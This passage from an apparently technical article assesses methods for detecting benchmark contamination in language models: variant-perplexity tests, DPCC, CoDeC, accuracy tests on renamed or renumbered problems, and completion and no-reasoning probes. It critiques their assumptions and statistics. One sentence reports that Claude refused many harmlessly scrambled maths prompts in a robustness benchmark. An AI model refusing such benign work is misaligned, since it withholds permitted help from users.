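On average, the ten-variant test beat the best rival in each condition by 21.5 points, but the comparison is unfair to some of the rivals. After one epoch on Qwen, plain perplexity had a macro-F1 of 34.9, while a test that flags every program in this set gets 33.4. Plain perplexity scored so low because its cut-off was −21.65, apparently a perplexity of 21.65 with the sign flipped, while the one program shown scored −1.95. A cut-off so far from typical values puts almost every program on the same side, so the macro-F1 is little evidence of how well perplexity ranks members above non-members. AUC would have avoided the problem, but the paper doesn't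 report it.

### One chance in eleven

A rule without a threshold needs a stronger assumption than neighbourhood comparison does. For an unseen program, the original and its variants must be equally likely to have the lowest perplexity. With ten variants, the original would then have the lowest perplexity by chance one time in eleven, giving a false positive rate of 9.1%. With three variants, the rate would be 25%.

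The published wording has advantages over its variants in this comparison. The author usually picked the names that suited the program best, so a language model asked for ten alternatives has to choose from less suitable ones. It may also choose a misleading name, as it did for the ship-loading program. In Nik Khah's experiment, the original sentence scored better than its edited copy in at least 92% of pairs. If an original scored better than each of ten copies that often, it would score better than all of them at least 43% of the time (0.92 to the tenth power).

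The testbed could not reveal this because of how the team chose its problems. Before any further training, they scored every problem and its variants with the unmodified model and removed each problem whose original already had the lowest perplexity. They did this to exclude problems that the model had seen in pretraining. But the filter used the same rule as the detector, so it also removed every unseen problem whose published wording was simply the most natural, and those are the problems that cause false positives. The filter therefore guaranteed that the false positive rate started at zero.

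The filter left 2,112 problems for Qwen and 4,412 for Llama. If the team started from all 10,000 APPS problems, the filter removed 79% for Qwen and 56% for Llama, but they may have started from fewer. Their detector, applied to the released models, flags 70.0% of APPS for Qwen2.5-7B and 48.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, which is another estimate of the share removed. The starting set had at least 4,412 problems, so the filter must have removed at least 52% for Qwen. Under the equal-likelihood premise, it would have removed only 9% of unseen problems.

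APPS has been public since 2021 and draws on popular coding sites, so many of the removed problems were probably in the training data. The others were unseen problems whose original version still had lower perplexity than its variants. The testbed can't separate the two groups, and its F1 scores apply only to the problems that weren't removed.

False alarms returned during training even in this favourable set. After five epochs, the test caught about 98% of the members for Qwen and over 99% for Llama. The reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that it also wrongly flagged about 17% of the held-out programs for Qwen and about 31% for Llama. Training on half of the set may have taught the models how APPS solutions usually name things, which would lower the loss on the held-out originals more than on their renamed copies. Banaei and colleagues saw a similar spillover to research papers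 that they had never inserted.

### Ninety per cent of BigCodeBench

The same paper applies the test to 15 released models and four benchmarks, this time without a filter. The table gives the percentage of items flagged for five of the models.

| Model | BigCodeBench | APPS | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 97.4 | 83.5 | 87.8 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 94.8 | 54.5 | 26.8 | 1.9 |
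| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.9 | 70.0 | 70.7 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct | 91.5 | 42.7 | 22.6 | 10.3 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 58.2 | 41.3 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

*SrDetection* treats the rates for BigCodeBench as a sign of leakage that a search for overlapping text would miss. It notes that the other three columns broadly agree with an earlier study based on such searches, which found more leakage in APPS than in HumanEval and little in MBPP.

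Leakage is unlikely to explain the high flag rates on BigCodeBench, which came out in June 2024. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Coder in November 2023, and Meta gives December 2023 as the cutoff for Llama 3.1's pretraining data. Neither model can have trained on the published benchmark, yet the test flags more than 90% of it for both. Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024 and could have trained on it, but its rates are about the same.

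The 91.5% rate is more likely to arise because the published solutions are worded more conventionally than their rewrites than because they resemble older code. BigCodeBench tasks make heavy use of popular libraries, where programmers choose many names by habit. Pandas users usually call a table "df", for example, and any other name is less predictable. One defence of the rate is that dates are weak evidence for code, because programmers copy and adapt old programs, and *SrDetection* itself criticises date-based tests for this reason. Some BigCodeBench solutions may well resemble older code, but for that to explain the rate, nine items in ten would need an older source whose wording was closer to the published version than to any of the ten rewrites.

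MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, violates the premise in the opposite direction. If every item were unseen, the test should still flag about 9% of them, and exposure could only raise that rate. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the rate is 1.9%. Across hundreds of problems, that is too low to be chance, so the rewrites must usually be more predictable to the model than the published solutions. The test could therefore miss a leaked MBPP program because its original names were odd.

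Suppose that a share m of a benchmark leaked, that the test catches a share s of the leaked items, and that the original wins by itself in a share w of the clean ones. The test then flags

f = m × s + (1 − m) × w

The test flags 94.8% of BigCodeBench problems for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. If it flags every leaked problem (s = 1) and 1/11 of unleaked ones (w = 1/11), that rate implies that 94% of the benchmark leaked. If w is 0.948 instead, the same rate implies that nothing leaked. The flagged share alone can't distinguish between these cases. An evaluator can estimate w by running the same variants through models too old to have seen the benchmark, although w also varies with the model.

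Comparisons between models are more informative than any single rate because they hold the wording fixed. On HumanEval, the rates range from 6.7% for StarCoder2-3B to 87.8% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Larger models may also prefer conventional names more strongly, but a spread that wide is hard to explain without some difference in exposure.

### Checking whether the copies are a fair match

An evaluator can also measure the effect of the wording instead of assuming it is zero. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested one such method, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference. The evaluator cuts a dataset into snippets, trains a small generator on some of them, and has it write new endings for the rest. One classifier learns to tell real endings from generated ones using the text alone, and a second also uses the target model's loss statistics. Only the improvement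 from adding those statistics counts as evidence that the model trained on the real text.

The method works if the generated endings resemble the real ones. With 2,000 texts per dataset, about the size of a benchmark, they did not. The text-only classifier had AUCs between 0.79 and 0.90, and adding the loss statistics raised them by at most 0.03. The method gave the right verdict in 12 of 32 cases, fewer than the 16 it would have got right by always answering "not trained". When Zarzecki and colleagues used endings from a generator trained on nearly all of each dataset, the text-only AUCs fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and the method got 23 of 32 right.

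A benchmark rarely contains enough text to train such a generator, and GSM8K's test set was too small for the method. Renaming variables needs no generator and leaves most of a text unchanged, so renamed copies may match the originals more closely. But *SrDetection* does not report a comparable check of how easily a classifier could tell its rewrites from the originals.

### When only the replies are visible

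*SrDetection* also includes a test for models that return text without probabilities. It gives the model the first part of a program and, separately, the first part of each of ten variants. For each version, it counts the seven-token sequences in the reply that also occur in the rest of that version. The test flags the program if the original's overlap is higher than that of all ten variants. After one epoch of training, this barely beat guessing, with a macro-F1 of 53.0 on Qwen and 49.6 on Llama. After five epochs, the scores were 81.9 and 78.5.

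Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts*, start from a seemingly opposite premise. They expect renaming variables or inserting code that never runs to change a model's completions of unseen code but not of memorised code. In their example, a model that has memorised a short function completes it identically after an unused variable is inserted, while a model that has not seen the function writes a different loop.

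The two premises conflict less than they seem to, because the tests compare the replies with different texts. Jiang and colleagues measure similarity to the original ending, but *SrDetection* compares each reply with the ending of the renamed version. If a model recites the original ending with the old names even after the opening is renamed, its replies look stable by the first measure and don't match by the second. Either result would count as evidence of memorisation. The tests give conflicting results if renaming stops the recitation altogether, as a one-token change sometimes did in experiments by Stoehr and colleagues.

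Jiang and colleagues train a classifier on similarity and perplexity features instead of using a fixed rule. They assume that the evaluator already knows roughly 20% of the training data, which outside evaluators seldom do. They report AUC gains of up to 102% over earlier methods, but since AUC can't exceed 1, a gain that large means the earlier method scored below 0.5. *Semantic Membership Inference Attack against Large Language Models* also trains a network, using the target model's responses to edited copies of a text. It reports an AUC of 0.674 on Wikipedia text for the largest Pythia model, against 0.589 for the next best test.

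### DPCC and reworded benchmarks

DPCC applies this comparison to whole benchmarks. Weijia Shi, one of the researchers behind Min-K%, released it as code in 2023. It uses a reference model to write many reworded copies of each item, then measures the target model's loss on the original and every copy. An item counts as suspicious if fewer than 10% of its copies have a lower loss than the original. The benchmark counts as contaminated if more than 85% of its items are suspicious.

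These cut-offs have no published derivation. In *Worries that I have with this implementation*, Yeyito discusses running DPCC on models from a public leaderboard. Another user asked where 0.1 and 0.85 came from, since the paper did not mention them, and Yeyito traced them to the code repository. Yeyito also cut the copies per item from 100 to 50 because of memory limits, and found that scores changed by at most 0.04.

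DPCC's form of the equal-likelihood premise is that an unseen original is equally likely to take any of 51 places among its 50 copies. If so, it lands in the first five 9.8% of the time, and a clean benchmark should score about 0.10. *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy* (2024) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on general instructions with or without half of a benchmark's items. In the contaminated runs, the items appeared either as published or as reworded by GPT-4. The table shows the DPCC scores, with five repetitions of the contaminated items.

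| Benchmark | No items added | Published items | Reworded items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| MMLU | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| ARC | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The values in the first column are within a factor of three of 0.10, so the premise holds roughly here, and much better than it did for BigCodeBench. The model may have seen some of these public benchmarks in pretraining, which would raise the figures. The 0.85 cut-off missed every contaminated model, but a lower one would have caught the published GSM8K items.

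MMLU and ARC, which are multiple-choice tests with short answers, gave no signal even when the model had trained on the exact items five times. *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy* notes that fine-tuning that optimises only the answer keeps the model from memorising the question, so DPCC has no memorised wording to find.

The last column shows that DPCC did not detect training on reworded problems. Training on reworded GSM8K left the score at 0.12, against 0.14 with no contamination, yet the same kind of training raised accuracy on the affected items by an average of 13 percentage points across five models and the four benchmarks. DPCC missed it because exposure to one rewording lowers the loss on the original and on other rewordings by similar amounts. In the 40-token example, the unseen problem has a total loss of 80.0 nats as published and 86.6 renamed.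 If training on a third version lowers each loss by 20 nats, the losses become 60.0 and 66.6. The gap is still 6.6 nats, so the test result does not change.

Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, reported a much larger contrast on released models. On Qwen2.5-Math, DPCC scores fell from 0.730 for the original MATH to 0.191 for a paraphrased version, and from 0.420 to 0.062 for GSM8K. On DeepSeek-Math, they fell from 0.366 to 0.104 for MATH and from 0.052 to 0.028 for GSM8K. Lan and colleagues conclude that DPCC fails when a developer trains on paraphrases.

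Their experiment seems to have reversed the roles and tested the paraphrase. If Qwen2.5-Math trained on the published MATH problems, a paraphrase is not the version it memorised, so DPCC should return a score near 0.10 for it. The fall from 0.730 to 0.191 therefore shows that the signal depends on the exact wording. The reworded GSM8K column in the table above supports the same conclusion, and it directly shows what happens after training on paraphrases, which this experiment does not.

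These scores also show why the cut-off matters. Qwen2.5-Math scores 0.730 on MATH, seven times above chance, yet the benchmark still counts as clean under DPCC's rule.

### Changing the context and leaving the wording alone

CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context) tests for contamination without using edited copies. In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026) score each item twice, once by itself and once after another item drawn at random from the same dataset. They leave out the first ten tokens, where the switch between texts disturbs the model, and average over five draws. The CoDeC score is the share of items whose average log-probability falls when the other item comes first.

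An example from a dataset usually helps a model that has never seen the dataset, because it shows the format, vocabulary and kind of question to expect. A model trained on the dataset already knows these, and the added text may disturb a memorised sequence. The item's own tokens are the same with and without the example, so neither the choice of names nor the number of tokens can bias the comparison. The comparison now assumes that an example helps a model that is new to the dataset.

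Zawalski and colleagues found scores above 80% for nearly all datasets in a model's training data and below 60% for nearly all others. They treat scores in between as ambiguous. Ranking whole datasets by score gave an AUC of 0.999 across 13 models, compared with 0.757 for the plain loss and 0.896 for the zlib ratio. However, the training datasets were mostly large general sources such as Wikipedia and ArXiv, while the unseen ones were recent benchmarks, news and websites, so the two groups differed in more than whether the model had trained on them.

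Fine-tuning provides a cleaner test. It raised CoDeC scores above 90% on every dataset tested. Training on MMLU also raised the score for MMLU questions that the model had not seen, and training on cropped or otherwise altered MMLU text raised the score for the original text. CoDeC can therefore detect some variant contamination that DPCC misses. It does so by measuring familiarity with a kind of text, so a high score does not prove that any particular item was in the training data.

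Zarzecki and colleagues found that this makes CoDeC a coarse test. On four parts of the Pile and four sizes of Pythia, CoDeC flagged both the training text and the held-out text every time, so it was right in 16 of 32 cases. They then tested three sizes of OLMo 2, whose developers had used GSM8K's training problems but not its test problems. CoDeC flagged the training problems for one size and the test problems for two. They recommend using CoDeC to compare many models on one dataset and look for outliers, not to certify a single benchmark.

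The premise can also fail. If a dataset's items have little in common, another item is only noise, and unseen datasets of this kind score up to 60%. A thousand near-identical items score low even if the model trained on them. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scores above 99% on everything, apparently because its chat training leads it to predict a reply where the second text begins.

Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) used CoDeC in *Structural Chain-of-Thought* to audit the test data for a new training method. They compared recent models with Pythia-1.4B, whose training data predates both MATH and GSM8K. They also scored GSM8K+, their version of GSM8K that keeps each word problem but changes the meanings of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

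| Model | MATH | GSM8K | GSM8K+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 14.9% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26.3% | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9% | 28.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 51.2% | 34.9% | 0.0% |
| Falcon3-3B-Instruct | 70.8% | 78.1% | 0.0% |

Only Falcon3 reaches even the ambiguous range on the absolute scale. Qwen3-4B scores three times as high as Pythia on MATH and over twenty times as high on GSM8K, and Senatorov and colleagues infer that much of MATH's test set can be solved by recall. The method doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because a model trained on many school maths problems would learn their style without having seen the test items, and Pythia differs from the newer models in many ways besides exposure to the two benchmarks.

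The zeros for GSM8K+ are also weaker evidence than they look, because a model that has memorised every story in a benchmark can still score zero on an altered version. The word problems are the same ones that gave Falcon3 a score of 78.1%, so the models still have whatever exposure they had to them. If the scored text includes the new definitions of the four operations, every item shares an unfamiliar format, and one example will help any model to predict the next. Zawalski and colleagues warn that added labels and instructions lower the score for this reason, even on training data.

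## Changing names and numbers to test accuracy

Contrast tests compare how well a model predicts different versions of a text. Many researchers make the same edits but have the model solve both versions and count the correct answers. Accuracy and perplexity measure different things, and either can change without the other, though people often treat a drop in accuracy after a harmless-looking edit as proof of memorisation.

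### Predicting a question and solving it

In an accuracy test, the model receives the question as input and doesn't have to predict it, as it does in a perplexity test. In the earlier 40-token example, the new variable name had a loss of 6 nats where it first appeared. A model solving the problem only has to copy that name into its solution, which is much easier than predicting it. Renaming can therefore raise perplexity a lot without changing accuracy.

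Changing the numbers can also make a problem unsolvable while leaving its text about as predictable as before. For example, if the 8 and 16 in the five-variable problem become 10 and 19, no real numbers satisfy the conditions. A model that solves it in the usual way will still give an answer.

The table lists the four combinations. In it, "rises" means that the edit increases perplexity more than it would for a model that had never seen the problem.

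| Perplexity after the edit | Accuracy after the edit | What this supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little change | Little change | The model does not depend on the published wording | It may have trained on several variants |
| Rises | Little change | The model has memorised some of the text, but can solve the problem anyway | Its score may still have gained from training on the method |
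| Little change | Falls | The edited problem is harder or faulty | The model may have memorised the answer but not the text |
| Rises | Falls | The model has memorised the text, and this probably inflated its score | The edit may also have made the problem harder |

An evaluator who measures only accuracy can't tell the third row from the fourth. Most of the studies below are in that position.

### Renaming variables in Putnam problems

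Hao and colleagues applied their renaming method to every problem from the Putnam, a North American university competition, between 1938 and 2024. The resulting benchmark, PutnamGAP, appeared in August 2025. For each of its 1,051 original problems, it includes four renamed copies and one rewrite that changes the numbers but keeps the plan of the solution. OpenAI's o3 solved 51.5% of the originals. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, and the last column is the simple mean over all 18 models tested.

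| Edit | Example of a new name | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mean of 18 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive phrase | populationDensity | +1.3 | −3.1 | −0.8 |
| Unrelated words | walnutVioletTerrace | −3.8 | −4.1 | −2.7 |
| Misleading mathematical term | primeFieldOrder | −2.0 | −5.6 | −2.9 |
| Random characters | xcQ7h2ZfRw9v | −4.7 | −5.4 | −3.2 |
| Rewrite with new numbers | | −12.9 | −14.9 | −10.0 |

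o3 loses an average of 2.3 points across the four kinds of renaming. The abstract gives its loss under renaming as 4.7 points, which is the result for random characters alone.

Hao and colleagues see the losses as consistent with leaked data, but the differences between the rows are evidence against leakage as the main cause. All four renamings remove every original variable name, so each should disrupt a memorised text about equally. Yet the average loss is 0.8 points with descriptive names and four times as much with random characters. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from how awkward the new names are to work with. Descriptive names might help a model understand the problem, which would hide some of the loss from disrupted memorisation, but they would have to help a good deal to explain the gap.

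Awkward names can lower accuracy through copying errors alone. If a proof uses a random string 200 times and the model copies it correctly 99.9% of the time, the chance of getting every copy right is 82%. Not every copying error invalidates a proof, but the grader in this study failed any proof with a skipped step. The grader was a language model, and 803 of the 1,051 problems ask for proofs. The grader's precision and recall exceeded 97% on a checked sample, but an error rate of 2% or 3% is about the size of the renaming effect. If it also wrongly failed more proofs when the names were garbled, that could account for part of the loss.

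The rewrites reduce accuracy far more, but, as in the earlier buoy problem, they can change more than the numbers. A ten-point drop could come from the model no longer being able to rely on what it memorised, from harder mathematics, or from both.

### New numbers in school and competition problems

The best-known experiment with number substitution, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers. The team filled each template 50 times to make 50 test sets of 100 questions, then ran 25 models on them. For 21 of the models, accuracy on the original questions was above the centre of the distribution of scores on the new sets. When the team changed only names, such as those of people and foods, the original score was close to the centre. When they changed the numbers, accuracy fell further and varied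 more.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation. They kept the new numbers close to the original ranges to limit the effect of harder arithmetic. Still, the 25 results are not independent, because every model answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to have easier numbers than typical versions generated from the same templates, every model would do better on them. The drop was also negligible for some models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o.

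The team also presents the spread between test sets as a sign of fragile reasoning. For Gemma 2 9B, the best and worst of the 50 sets were more than 12 points apart, but chance produces gaps of this size. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its score has a standard deviation of 4 points, so the best and worst of 50 sets would typically differ by about 18. The expected gap is somewhat smaller if the model consistently finds some questions easy and others hard, but a 12-point gap would still not be unusual.

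*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes changing a problem's numbers from changing the method needed to solve it. Mathematically trained annotators edited 279 of the hardest MATH problems in two ways. The simple edit changes the answer but keeps the solution method. The hard edit looks just as small, but the original method no longer works.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
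|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% |

The 16.49-point drop the abstract gives for o1-mini is the difference between its accuracy on the simple edits and on the hard edits. The simple edits did not lower its accuracy. The hard edits produce new, harder problems, so a drop is expected even from a model with no memory of the originals.

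Individual mistakes are more informative than the averages. One original problem is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from ten around a table sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a set order, and the first and third must both sit next to the second. Only a third of the consecutive arrangements qualify, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this wrong in 10 of 20 attempts, and in three of those failures it reduced the problem to the original and answered 1/12. Huang and colleagues examined 20 errors from each model and estimate that this kind of mistake accounts for 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Those samples are small, and a model could also misread the new condition without having seen the old problem.

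*MATH-Perturb* includes 164 problems from MATH's training set, which developers may legitimately use, and 115 from its test set. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 45.1% on the original training problems to 35.4% on simple edits of them, while on test problems it went from 24.3% to 26.1%. MetaMath-13B, which its developers trained on reworked versions of MATH's training problems, fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on training problems and rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on test problems. The annotators made the same kind of edit to both groups, so harder arithmetic probably doesn't explain the difference. For these two weaker models, much of the lost accuracy probably came from familiarity with the published problems.

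### Recent frontier models

*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of this kind. For each benchmark problem, GPT-5 wrote a template, a generator of valid new inputs and a program that computes the answer. The program had to reproduce the published answer before the team used it on new inputs. The team then tested 16 models, all released in 2025, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

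On AIME 2024, average accuracy fell from 84.46% to 70.25%, and every model scored lower. On AIME 2025, which has been public for less time, the drop was half as large. Accuracy rose by 0.35 points on GSM8K, which is widely circulated but easy. It barely changed on Beyond-AIME, which is hard but less widely used. Cheng and colleagues conclude that accuracy drops only on problems that are both hard and familiar, and that the drop therefore reflects familiarity with particular problems.

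This is better evidence than a drop on one benchmark, because the same procedure left two other benchmarks unaffected. Six experts also checked the variants of both AIME sets and Beyond-AIME and accepted all of them. But the AIME 2024 result comes from 30 problems, so a 14-point drop is only about four problems. The confidence intervals are calculated across models, so they don't account for the chance that a different 30 problems would have given a different result.

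Competition authors choose numbers that make a problem work out neatly, so new inputs can also remove a shortcut that the original numbers allowed. In the two failures that *VeRA* prints, the model solved the original problem, then reused a feature of that solution on inputs where the feature no longer applied. Memory could cause this, but so could a plausible generalisation by a model that had never seen the problem. The controls can't rule out that some AIME 2024 problems became harder.

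Changing the names and numbers in school mathematics problems has a small effect on the accuracy of strong models. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared 14 model settings on GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic. Accuracy was 0.9 points lower on GSM-Symbolic for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.3 for GPT-5 and 2.2 for o3. GPT-5.1 lost 2.2 points with minimal reasoning and 5.2 with medium reasoning. The average loss was 2.4 points, against 1.2 for paraphrases that kept the numbers, so about half of the loss may come from rewording.

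Their own variants keep the numbers and answer but change the story, which lowered GSM8K scores by an average of 4.0 points. However, they discarded many variants on which three other models agreed, because those were probably easy. That filter would lower any model's scores, regardless of its training data.

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested the newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on AIME 2024 and 2025. They scrambled the text in 13 ways, such as reversing words or writing the problem in a zigzag, and told the model how to undo each change. One edit resembles renaming. It writes p as "3(p)" and defines the new symbol in the question, so the mathematics and the answer stay the same. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro coped well, while open models' accuracy fell by up to 54% on average across the edits. Some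 wrong answers are unrelated to whether a model remembers the problem. Claude refused many of the scrambled prompts, and refusals count as wrong. Replies that reach the 32,000-token limit also count as wrong, and this is more likely when the model must first unscramble the question.

### Other reasons for a drop

The effect of new numbers on accuracy depends on how the evaluator picks them. *LPDS* (2026) compares random sampling of variants with a search for difficult ones, and models score lower on the variants that the search finds. Golikov and colleagues avoid changing numbers because a model could then fail at either the reasoning or the calculation.

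If 5% of the edited problems have a wrong reference answer, a perfect solver loses five percentage points. Hao and colleagues had five o3 judges approve each rewrite and calculated that a flawed one would pass less than once in ten billion attempts. This assumes that the judges err independently, but five copies of one model will often make the same mistake. The calculation also uses a 4% error rate from an audit of 25 rejected rewrites, but that audit measures how often judges reject good rewrites, not how often they accept bad ones. The team checked 10% of the items by hand and found no substantive errors, which is better evidence that the rewrites are sound.

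The original questions can also be faulty. One GSM8K question gives a worker's weekly pay and asks for the total earned in April, without saying whether to count April as four weeks. A variant in *GSM-SEM* states the number of weeks, and models did better on it. The share of GSM8K questions that both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro miss fell from 2.12% to 0.76% after the rewriting in *VeRA*. Fixing such flaws can raise accuracy and so hide a drop from losing memorised answers. Singh and colleagues also found variants that human reviewers considered incorrect but for which the models still gave the expected answer, which they suspect is due to memorisation.

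Another example changes a problem's wording. In the first version, a shopper starts with $1,100 and has $11 left. The second version says that 1% of the money is left, which adds a step to nearly the same calculation and was often harder for the model.

Small changes in accuracy after renaming can be due to chance. *INDUCTION* (2026) renames the symbols in 30 logic problems. Accuracy fell from 40.0% to 33.3% for Gemini 3 and rose from 66.7% to 73.3% for GPT-5.2, but each change is only two problems, too few to be evidence of an effect. Counting how many answers change in each direction helps distinguish an effect from chance. When Hao and colleagues used random names in ALG514, a set of algebra word problems, 35 problems went from right to wrong and 13 from wrong to right. The 13 are a measure of how many answers can flip for reasons other than harm from the edit, and the excess of 22 is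 too large to be chance (p = 0.002). *MathAdv* (2026) found a similar imbalance with theorem provers, models that write machine-checked proofs. For most of them, problems solved only in the original form outnumbered those solved only in an equivalent form rewritten by experts.

Some problems may also be fragile for every model. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) labels problems by whether a model's answer survives a set of edits. The labels agreed in all 20 pairs where two of its four open models had a label for the same competition problem. This suggests that fragility depends more on the problem than on the model's training, though models trained on the same websites could also have memorised the same problems.

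### Finishing a question from its opening

When accuracy drops after names or numbers are changed, the cause is uncertain. Two other probes test for memorisation more directly, and neither requires the likelihood of the question.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the start of a question and had them continue it. The first 40% of one MATH-500 question reads "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B continued with the exact original ending, about whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question, about divisors. Nothing in the opening points to 2²⁴, so Qwen had almost certainly been trained on this text or a close copy.

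The table gives the share of questions each model completed exactly, for different amounts of visible text. The LiveMathBench problems are newer and come from its May 2025 version.

| Model | MATH-500, 40% shown | 60% | 80% | LiveMathBench, 40% shown | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.2% | 54.6% | 65.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 21.2% | 40.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
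| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6% | 3.8% | 17.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% |

The Llama row shows how easy the endings are to guess. With 80% of the question visible, Llama completed 17.8% of MATH-500, perhaps because the last few words are often a stock phrase. With 40% visible, guessing almost never works, so Qwen2.5-Math-7B's completion rate of 39.2% is strong evidence that much of MATH-500 was in its training data. With 40% visible, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 5 of 30 problems from AIME 2024 and none from AIME 2025.

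Wu and colleagues also checked whether the continuation contained the correct answer. Given 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the correct answer on 53.6% of MATH-500 and 2.0% of LiveMathBench, while Llama did so on 2.4% and 1.0%. A few of these answers may be lucky guesses, because the check covers only the final value.

Failing to complete a question is much weaker evidence than completing it, since a model can carry a detectable trace of a text without reproducing it. The results also depend on the exact wording. Lan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math the first 40% of each question and sampled 16 continuations. They scored the best match with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. On MATH, the score was 0.621 for the published questions and 0.267 for paraphrases. The share of questions with at least one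 correct answer among the 16 attempts fell from 38.6% to 19.1% on MATH and from 39.8% to 17.6% on GSM8K.

As they did for their DPCC scores, the team reworded the test questions, not the training data. Still, the result suggests that a developer who trained on paraphrases could pass this probe on the published benchmark.

### Answering without reasoning

Lan and colleagues designed the Zero-CoT Probe to work despite paraphrasing. The probe suppresses the chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning that a model produces before its answer. For an open model, the evaluator writes the beginning of the reply, up to where the final answer goes, and the model fills in the rest. For a closed model, the evaluator instructs the model to give only the answer.

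A model with no room to write out its reasoning can answer a multi-step problem either by calculating internally or by recalling the answer. Comparing its accuracy on the published problem and on a reworded copy with different numbers of similar size can separate the two. For instance, one problem has 6 books in a stack 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch, so each book has 160 pages. The copy has 5 notebooks in a stack 15 inches thick, with 90 pages to the inch, so the answer is 270. Internal calculation should work about equally well on both, but recalling 160 would give the wrong answer to the copy.

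The team first tested two models on the training problems of GSM8K and MATH, which the models' developers say they used for training. GSM1k, a newly written set of school problems, serves as a control because it was released after both models' training data was collected. The table gives the share of problems each model answered correctly without reasoning.

| Model and benchmark | Published | Reworded, same numbers | Reworded, new numbers |
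|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K | 29.7% | 27.3% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1k | 16.0% | | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1k | 23.3% | | 22.2% |

Rewording the problem lowered Qwen2.5-Math's accuracy on MATH by 6 points, and changing the numbers lowered it by another 12. Rewording therefore weakened the memorised link between question and answer much less than it weakened verbatim completion. On GSM1k, changing the numbers made little difference, which suggests that the copies are about as hard as the originals. MATH has no equivalent control. Human raters judged 94 of 100 sampled MATH copies equal in difficulty to the original, but people rate a problem by working through it. A problem with tidy numbers might be easier to solve in one step, even if the written solutions are equally long.

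With normal reasoning, the gap disappeared. Qwen2.5-Math solved 95.8% of the published GSM8K training problems and 96.2% of the renumbered copies. An ordinary accuracy test would not have detected that the model had trained on these problems. This limits what the flat GSM8K result in *VeRA* can show, because a strong model can solve easy school problems whether or not it remembers them.

To summarise a gap, Lan and colleagues convert its p-value into a "contamination confidence":

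BF = 1 / (−e × p × ln p), confidence = BF / (BF + 1)

The formula applies when p is below 1/e (about 0.37). Otherwise BF is 1 and the confidence is 0.5. BF is an upper limit on how strongly the data favour a real gap over no gap. A p-value of 0.05 gives a BF of 2.46 and a confidence of 0.71. The name is misleading in two ways. The figure is the highest probability the data could justify, starting from even odds, so the true probability may be lower. It is also the probability of a gap between the two sets, which slightly harder copies would produce without any contamination. With enough problems, a small difference in difficulty would push the confidence close to 1.

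A controlled experiment gives stronger support. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math on six paraphrases of each problem in half of Omni-MATH and held back the other half. Without reasoning, the model correctly answered 26.7% of 1,000 published problems from the exposed half and 16.7% of their renumbered copies. The held-back half had a confidence of 0.55 for accuracy. The probe therefore detected variant contamination in the kind of setting where perplexity did little better than guessing in Liang and colleagues' experiments.

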